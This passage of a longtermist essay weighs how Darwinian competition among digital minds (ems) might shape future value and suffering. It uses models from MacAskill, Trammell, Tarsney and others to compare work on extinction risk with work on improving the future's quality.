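If Caplan is right that employers would copy people who don't mind endless work, fewer ems will be miserable, but the em world will also contain less friendship, family life and fun. Someone who cares only about how people feel may see this as an improvement, while someone who thinks a good life needs more than contentment will see it as a loss.

Alexander is in the second group. He grants that it is hard for a utilitarian to object to a world of people who are really happy working 18 hours a day. But he points out that people in *Brave New World* also have safety, plenty of food and full employment. He is willing to defend his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

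Alexander also doubts that ems would stay as human as Hanson suggests. Hanson expects that some ems might alter their minds to suppress sexual desire, but Alexander thinks employers would go much further. They could keep workers on a perfect stimulant that stopped their attention from wandering, or control the parts of the mind that produce pleasure and use them to reward work. He sees almost no interesting difference between this and what he calls the "Ascended Economy", in which companies without human workers, owners or customers trade only with each other. For example, one firm might make batteries for trucks, which carry raw materials to other firms, which make more trucks.

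In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander accepts nearly everything the book says about its main subject and disagrees only on side topics, such as how likely the scenario is. That is mostly fair as a description of the economics, but the alterations to ems' minds are not a side topic when judging the value of their lives. Hanson's defence relies on ems enjoying their work, and an employer has a reason to make work enjoyable only if that is the cheapest way to get it done. It might be, because pleasure that once took a good meal or a holiday to produce could cost an employer almost nothing. A subsistence economy could then contain a great deal of pleasure, though fear might be just as cheap to produce.

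### Suffering

The loss of what we value and the amount of suffering need separate forecasts. Bostrom's unconscious economy would lose most of what we value without containing much suffering, and a future that kept many good things could still contain an enormous amount of suffering.

Tomasik connects suffering with learning. Simple organisms follow fixed genetic rules, so a species adapts only as individuals with bad rules die. An animal that can learn adapts within its own lifetime, and pain is part of how it learns to avoid what harms it. Animals with more complex minds can imagine falling off a cliff without actually falling, but imagining it can also frighten them. Selection favoured all of this because it helped animals survive and reproduce, regardless of how it felt.

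Wild animals are the clearest example of what selection can lead to. Tomasik points out that a species can persist at the bottom of the food chain, with predators and parasites living off it, as long as enough of its members reproduce. Many species manage this by having huge numbers of young. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs and the population is stable, two of the offspring will live to breed on average, and the other 99.9% will die first. If tadpoles can suffer, and if dying of hunger or in a predator's mouth outweighs any enjoyment in a few days of life, most frogs' lives are bad. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the species can persist whether or not they are true.

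These numbers may not apply to digital minds. An em can wait to copy itself until it can pay for the copy, so it doesn't have to produce a thousand young in the hope that one will survive. Deletion may also hurt less than starvation. But the frog example still shows that selection can keep a way of life going for hundreds of millions of years even if that life is bad for nearly everyone who lives it.

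Tomasik thinks that stopping this competition would probably not end suffering. A civilisation that had brought selection under control might run detailed simulations of Earth's past and so repeat the suffering of wild animals on an astronomical scale. It might also use minds that learn from something like pain, even without competition. Its members could still threaten to cause suffering, as Alice did to get Bob's resources.

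Tomasik is still more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition. Less conflict would leave more room for exchanges that benefit everyone, and a civilisation without rivals could let its minds learn more slowly if that was less painful. He also notes that intelligence can sometimes replace trial and error. To find the highest value of 2 + *x* − *x*², one could try many values of *x* and keep the best, but anyone who knows calculus can set the derivative, 1 − 2*x*, to zero and get *x* = ½. If future minds can work out more answers this way, they may need less pain to learn, even under competition. This depends on whether pain is necessary for fast learning or is just the method evolution happened to find, and nobody knows which.

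### Whether we can trust our own judgement

Everyone who compares these futures uses values that selection helped to produce, so we may judge the results of competition favorably partly because competition shaped our values. This weakens one of Millidge's arguments, which offers affection, play and curiosity as evidence that competition can create good things. A species with very different instincts would probably admire its own just as much. A commenter on his talk suggested that evolution could have given tool-using animals social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

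The opposite mistake is to approve in advance of whatever values people come to hold. Alexander complains about people who say that their ancestors were wrong to resist change and that they themselves will welcome any future change. He suspects that they are imagining values only slightly more progressive than their own. They would be horrified if they imagined descendants who approved of rape. Past generations' misjudgments about the future are a reason for modesty, but they don't show that every future its inhabitants like is good.

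Jim Buhler makes a more general argument about judgement in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025). By optimistic longtermism, he means the view that we can and should improve the far future by preventing existential catastrophes or making the future bigger. An earlier post, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, sets out the argument in two premises:

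1. Beliefs about which actions make the far future better depend on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.
2. Evolution never favoured people who got these judgement calls right, even indirectly.

Buhler concludes that we aren't justified in having any firm view about what would make the far future better. Philosophers call this kind of argument "debunking" because it challenges a belief by explaining where it came from. The later post gives a reason to distrust optimism in particular, which is that people who felt there should be more people may have had more children, whether or not they were right, and some of us may have inherited that feeling.

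The argument doesn't support pessimism, because an unreliable judgment that the future will be good isn't evidence that it will be bad. Buhler acknowledges this and explains that he targeted optimistic longtermism because it is more popular than the pessimistic kind.

A commenter, Cody, replied that it is easy to invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief, such as that pessimism might have helped our ancestors notice danger. Before using such a story against a belief, Cody would want evidence from evolutionary psychology that selection explains it. Selection more plausibly gave people a desire to have sex and look after their children than an opinion about how many people should live a million years from now. Many people also feel that creating an extra happy person is neither good nor bad, which would be odd if evolution had favoured the belief that more people are better.

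Buhler answered that most people who feel this way aren't thinking about the far future. He was asking why those who do think about it are mostly optimists. The question is reasonable, but evolution seems an unlikely answer, because hardly anyone held views about the next million years until recently. People who worry that the future will be terrible may instead be less likely to join a movement devoted to preserving it.

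Another commenter, Richard, objected that if beliefs based on judgement calls are never justified, we can't even know that the world around us exists. Buhler replied that he was only claiming we should ask whether these particular judgement calls are reliable. Buhler has the stronger argument on this point. Evolution never selected people for getting quantum physics right either, but physicists can test their intuitions in experiments and give up the ones that fail. Nobody can check a judgement about whether a galaxy of hard-working ems would be better than an empty one.

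Hanson's sympathy for the ems, Alexander's horror at their lives and the hope that conscious minds will mostly enjoy themselves all depend on judgement calls about what makes a life worth living, which is a reason for all sides to be less confident. Research might eventually settle the factual disagreements, such as whether pain is needed for learning. But even someone who knew what an em felt during its working day would still have to decide whether that day was worth living.

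## What each view implies for work on existential risk

Donors and governments have to decide how to spend money long before anyone settles these disagreements. They can spend it on keeping humanity alive or on improving the futures in which it survives. Which does more good depends on how good those futures would be without that spending, and on whether anyone can make a lasting difference to them.

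### Survival and quality

MacAskill and Philip Trammell compare the two kinds of work by multiplying the probability of survival, *p*, by the expected value of the future given survival, *v*. They count humanity as surviving if nothing happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a future of nearly zero value. So the risk of an AI takeover that leaves almost nothing of value lowers *p*, as does the risk of extinction. They measure *v* as a share of the value of the best feasible future and assume that *v* is positive.

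With *p* at 0.8 and *v* at 0.1, which are close to MacAskill's own estimates, the expected value of the future is 0.08.

| | *p* | *v* | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Humanity is certain to survive | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The future is as good as feasible if humanity survives | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Perfecting the future would add 36 times as much value as guaranteeing survival. Raising *v* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. Achieving both would add more than the sum of the two gains, because survival is worth more when the future will be better.

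The ratio between the two gains is

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *v*) / *v*)

so it depends heavily on the estimates. It is only 1.9 if *p* is 0.65 and *v* is 0.5, but 361 if *p* is 0.95 and *v* is 0.05.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put *v* at less than 1%. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised it to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments that people might come to agree about what is good, or that a minority with good values might get much of what it wants through trade. He lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying these arguments in more depth. With *p* at 0.8, perfecting the future is worth 396 times as much as guaranteeing survival if *v* is 1%, and 76 times as much if *v* is 5%. New arguments alone changed the estimate by a factor of five or more, so further arguments could easily change it again.

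MacAskill and Trammell guess that disappointing futures are about 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Combining these guesses makes work on disappointing futures between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. They claim only that its value is at least in "the same ballpark", which suggests they don't put much trust in the exact numbers.

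The guess about neglect has better support than the guess about difficulty. The US government values preventing a death at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone has a similar personal interest in how settlers will use distant galaxies. But a foundation that worries about pandemics can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers alone, whereas a foundation that worries about a race to settle space has to persuade governments to agree on rules.

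The worlds that need saving are probably worse than average, and MacAskill and Trammell give an example of how much this could matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average value of the future, *v*, is therefore 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, since 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen there. The future they save is worth 1.9% on average (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%).

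If the badly run world's future were worth −1% instead, the average *v* would still be 9%, but preventing catastrophes would have no value (−0.95% + 0.95% = 0). Anyone who thinks that uncontrolled competition, which is most likely in badly run worlds, leads to terrible outcomes should take this possibility seriously, even if they expect most futures to be good.

### Who or what decides

These calculations assume people can raise *v*, which depends on whether agents or selection will decide the future, and on whether anyone can influence selection.

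If agents decide, the calculations apply as they stand. Each percentage point added to the probability of survival is worth a hundredth of *v*. Spreading good values raises *v* if the people who hold them keep them long enough to help decide what happens. Coordination helps groups trade and prevent threats, though it could also help a group with bad values carry out its plans. It doesn't matter how bad an evolutionary future would be, because there won't be one. But *v* could still be negative if those in charge were cruel or carried out threats against each other.

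If selection leads to the same end whatever people do, then *v* is fixed. Spreading values changes only the period before selection has done its work. Building coordination does no lasting good either, since by assumption it can't change where competition leads. Preventing extinction is then the only work that matters in the long run, and it is harmful if the selected future is worse than nothing. (It would still save the lives of people alive today.)

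If selection pushes every civilisation towards the same end, even human survival might matter less than it seems, because another civilisation could reach that end without us. MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. Aliens might also settle this part of the universe. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody else would eventually use the resources that humanity's descendants would have used. Human survival would then add only 40% of the selected future's value, or of its harm if that future is bad.

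Selection might instead have several end points, with early conditions determining which one it reaches. Assadi notes that constitutions and religions can last for centuries without being the most competitive arrangements. In 1787 John Adams expected America's new institutions to last for thousands of years, and wrote that if they "set out wrong, they will never be able to return", except by accident.

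Suppose that competition could settle into either of two equally likely arrangements, worth 0.3 and 0.05. Then *v* is 0.175, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.00175. Making the better arrangement one percentage point more likely is worth slightly more, 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.002. If the two arrangements were worth 0 and −0.25 instead, raising the chance of survival by one point would do harm (−0.00125), but making the better arrangement one point more likely would still be worth 0.002, because the gap between the arrangements is the same.

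In this case, even temporary coordination could have permanent effects, for example if it lasted just long enough for people to agree on rules for owning star systems. Spreading values would do the most good if the values helped the people who held them, or if they became part of an arrangement that nobody would gain by leaving. People might also do better to worry less about passing on their exact values and more about whether their successors will be able to enjoy their lives.

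The remaining possibility is that people can stop selection. Let *q* be the probability that they do, *c* the value of the future they would then choose, and *e* the value of the future if competition continues. Then

*v* = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *e*

The table shows how much one more percentage point of *p* or *q* is worth when *p* is 80%, *q* is 30% and *c* is 0.2.

| Value if competition continues (*e*) | *v* | One more point of survival | One more point of stopping competition |
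|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | +0.00095 | +0.0012 |
| −0.05 | 0.025 | +0.00025 | +0.0020 |
| −0.2 | −0.080 | −0.00080 | +0.0032 |

The worse an evolutionary future would be, the less survival is worth and the more coordination is worth. If *e* is −0.05, preventing extinction does good as long as people have more than a 20% chance of stopping competition. If *e* is −0.2, they need more than a 50% chance.

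The benefits of good values and coordination depend on each other. Spreading good values raises *c*, but this helps only if somebody stops competition before it changes those values. Coordination helps only if *c* is greater than *e*, that is, if people would choose something better than competition would have produced.

### Value erosion as an existential risk

Assadi points out that value erosion could count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition without making the future worthless. He thinks the best future could be many times better than a merely good one, partly because the range of possible future population sizes is so wide. He also thinks it would be strange to assume that whatever spreads best is always best. If he is right about both, a future shaped by evolution could be pleasant to live in and still be an existential catastrophe.

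This argument also requires that a much better future was possible. If selection was always going to lead to the same end, it is odd to say that humanity had great potential and lost it.

MacAskill and Trammell's way of measuring *v* has the same difficulty. Their best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, so if selection is certain to lead to the same end, that end is also the best feasible future. *v* is then close to 1, and there is almost nothing to improve. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will stop competition and create a future 100 times better, that future becomes the best feasible one. *v* falls to about 0.011, even though the world people should expect has hardly changed. So a low *v* is not in itself a reason to think that people can do much to improve the future. Comparisons between views of the future make sense only if they use the same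 scale.

Whether value erosion counts as an existential risk could affect what people work on. MacAskill and Trammell count only futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero as failures to survive, so a future that had lost 95% of its possible value would count as survival. An organisation working only on existential risk in this narrow sense would ignore that loss, while one using Bostrom's definition might prioritise it.

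### Whether anyone could prevent it

Assadi measures how tractable value erosion is by how much effort could reduce its probability:

Tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to prevent it)

If the best effort people could reasonably make would cut the probability from 18% to 16%, tractability is two percentage points.

He suspects the real figure is low compared with that for more immediate risks. The main reason to worry about value erosion is the belief that competition shapes history more than decisions do, but anyone who believes this should also doubt that their own decisions will make much difference.

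For example, suppose that if people mostly steer history, the chance of value erosion is 5% and effort would halve it. If competition mostly decides, the chance is 80% and effort would reduce it only to 79%. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely would put the overall chance at 42.5% and expect effort to reduce it by 1.75 percentage points. If they then became convinced that competition mostly decides, their estimate of the risk would rise to 80%, but the expected reduction would fall to one point, so they would have less reason to act despite being more worried.

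One point could still be worth a great deal, and history may not be a good guide to what is possible. Assadi notes that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global problems, so people's lack of choice in the past is weaker evidence about whether they can choose their future. Governments today can at least hold a conference on who may own asteroids, which hunter-gatherers couldn't have done about whether to allow farming.

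MacAskill and Trammell suggest working on small versions of the big questions. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their answer could set a precedent for who may claim stars. MacAskill and Trammell also say they were once very sceptical that anyone could do much about the risk of an AI takeover. Years of research and new organisations proved them wrong. Their experience is a good reason not to dismiss a new field, but it is weaker evidence that people can restrain competition. Researchers could start work on AI safety without their rivals' permission, but an agreement not to race does little unless the main competitors join.

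A global state is the most obvious way to stop competition, but it could also make the future worse. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, which Assadi quotes, Bryan Caplan argues that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable. With no free countries left, its rulers would see no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They also wouldn't need to borrow ideas from more successful rivals, and their economy and science could stagnate without the state falling behind. Stagnation might even protect them, since a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against changes that threaten the regime.

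Competition between states, which a world government would end, also helps limit tyranny. Suppose competition would lead to a future worth 0.05, a good world government to one worth 0.2, and a tyranny to one worth −0.1. Creating a world government is then a good bet only if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below 50%. If the tyranny would be worth −0.4, the chance has to be below 25%. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this probability, and a mistake could be impossible to undo.

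Hanson fears that a government without competitors would slowly decay. Such decay might eventually end a tyranny, but it could also bring down a good world government and let competition start again.

Assadi suggests that agreements between many parties may be more promising than a world government, because no single ruler would be in charge and people in a badly run country could still look abroad for something better. MacAskill similarly recommends aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can reach a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He thinks it would probably have a very low level of existential risk, room for many moral views and many futures still open. But if one group expanded as fast as it could while everyone else deliberated, fewer futures would soon remain open. A viatopia would therefore need enough coordination to restrain the fastest-expanding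 groups, without giving anyone enough power to end the deliberation.

### Effects that later events cancel

An intervention can succeed and still matter little if something later undoes its effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models programmes that try to put the world into a better state and rely on it staying there. In his main example, the better state is one in which intelligent life survives for the next thousand years.

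Two kinds of later event could leave the world as it would have been whether or not the programme succeeded. Humanity might survive because of the programme but destroy itself in a later war. Or it might die out because the programme failed, and another species might then build a civilisation in its place. If such events happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the programme's effect has a probability of e^(−*rt*) of lasting at least *t* years, and lasts 1/*r* years on average.

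Suppose that civilisation stays on Earth, that the better state is worth *b* more each year than the alternative, and that the programme makes this state more likely by *d*. If the Earth stays habitable for *T* years, the programme is worth

*d* × *b* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

which is close to *d* × *b* / *r* when *T* is much longer than 1/*r*.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about preventing extinction. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is *d*. He values civilisation on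 Earth at six billion healthy years per year. Multiplying this by *d* gives 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the effect lasts, so the effect has to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes.

The effect doesn't have to last nearly as long if people settle space. Tarsney assumes they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. The table shows the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

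| Cancelling events | If people stay on Earth | If people settle space |
|---|---|---|
| One every 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| One every 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| One every 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| One every million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people settle other stars, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so making these events ten times rarer can make the programme 10,000 times as valuable.

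These thresholds are much lower under less pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and life on Earth becomes 100 times as valuable as it is today, the effect only has to last about 170 years, even if nobody leaves the Earth.

Uncertainty about *r* also strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but it can make that case depend on an unlikely possibility. Suppose that people will settle space, and that there is a 99% chance that cancelling events happen once every thousand years on average and a 1% chance that they happen once every million years. The programme is then worth about 470,000 times as much as the health programmes, but nearly all of its value comes from the 1% chance. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism may depend on either disputed factual claims or a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

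His model applies to values and institutions as well as to survival. Strong competition is one thing that could cancel changes to them, whether the changes make their adopters more or less competitive. A campaign might persuade everyone to treat digital minds kindly, but companies that treat them badly might take over a few centuries later. Or kindness might turn out to be profitable, in which case it would probably have spread without the campaign.

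Competition doesn't cancel the benefits of survival in the same way, although it could reduce them. A programme that gives humanity an extra 1% chance of surviving is worth about as much, for each year its effects last, as one with a 1% chance of spreading values that would double how good each year is. But if competition replaces the new values after 10,000 years on average, while humanity typically survives for a million, the survival programme is worth about 100 times as much for a population that stays on Earth. If people settle space, it is worth about 14 million times as much by the figures in the table. So anyone who expects selection to keep changing people's values has a strong reason to prefer work on survival to spreading values, as long as they think the future that selection produces will be good.

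Tarsney assumes that a programme doesn't affect how often cancelling events happen. But restraining competition is meant to make them rarer, so his model leaves out much of the value of coordination. If competition is the main cause of these events, halving its effect would double the value of any other lasting improvement on Earth, and could make the improvement about 16 times as valuable while settlers were still spreading through the Milky Way. The ability to lock in values would have a similar effect, but it would also make bad values last longer.

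### Whether preventing extinction does more good than harm

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They first consider a future in which a civilisation like today's spreads through space, and find that whether this would be good depends on how much animals count. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but farmed animals probably don't have good lives, and there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. In their model, this future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, a creature with a million times as many neurons as another counts only a thousand times as much, so small animals have far more influence.

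They put more weight on what future agents will want. These agents might share the values we would have after careful reflection, or want things we consider neutral, but they are unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. Minds designed to be happy could also contain far more happiness than a similar number of working minds would contain suffering, so a fairly small amount of altruism could outweigh a lot of unintended harm.

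But this argument works only if future agents can shape the world as they wish, rather than competition shaping it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether selection would remove concern for others, and conclude that a considerable amount would survive. Even so, people need spare resources to act on that concern.

Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied with reasons to think that preventing extinction could be harmful in expectation. One is that people who give special weight to suffering can accept that most future people will be happy and still think that no amount of happiness makes up for the torment of others. Another is that a good future may need many things to go right together, while intense pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. This would make unplanned futures, including those shaped by selection, worse on average.

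Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer some of these pessimists by pointing out that if humanity died out, a worse civilisation might settle space instead. If other civilisations had a 50% chance of settling the same region after human extinction, a pessimist should prefer human survival only if those civilisations would be more than twice as bad as humans. At a 10% chance, they would have to be more than ten times as bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human values are more likely than those of other civilisations to overlap with our own, but nobody has seen another civilisation, so it is hard to argue for any particular ratio.

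Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is fairly little value in the hope that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide not to settle space if it would be bad. Descendants wise and unselfish enough to hold back would probably have settled space in a good way. The worst futures would be run by people or machines that don't care whether settlement is bad, and they wouldn't stop. Competition makes restraint harder, because everyone has to hold back and a single group of settlers could start the race.

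Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that work against extinction often also promotes peace and cooperation, and helps to prevent disasters that people would survive but that might leave them with worse institutions. These effects give pessimists a better reason to support such work, though they could also promote cooperation directly. They are also a reason not to make extinction more likely on purpose. Doing so would harm people alive today, and a failed attempt could leave survivors poorer, more violent and less able to agree on anything.

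*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) questions whether anyone can know if the far future will be good. Kruus thinks it is plausible that we know nothing about this, and probable that we at least know too little to ignore the uncertainty. If we know nothing, good and bad futures cancel out, and reducing existential risk becomes less cost-effective than some global health charities. If we know a little, the comparison also depends on how many people will live in the future.

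Kruus supports this with the record of forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political and economic forecasts for 20 years, found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should project populations more than about 30 years ahead. Kruus also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because anyone who could predict a future discovery would already have made it.

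These are good reasons for modesty, but they don't show that good and bad futures balance exactly. Tarsney notes that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's data declined towards chance but stayed significantly above it. Even a tiny advantage would matter if the future is large enough. Suppose that 10²⁴ people will live, with a 50% chance that their lives are good and a 50% chance that they are equally bad. Preventing extinction then has no expected long-term value. But if the chance that their lives are good is 50.1%, the expected value is equal to that of 2 × 10²¹ good lives. By the same reasoning, preventing extinction is disastrous if the chance is 49.9%, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

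Work on the quality of the future avoids part of this problem. Raising *v* from 0.05 to 0.06 does as much good as raising it from −0.06 to −0.05, so people can try to improve the future without knowing whether it will be good overall. They still need to know which changes would be improvements and whether those changes would last under competition.
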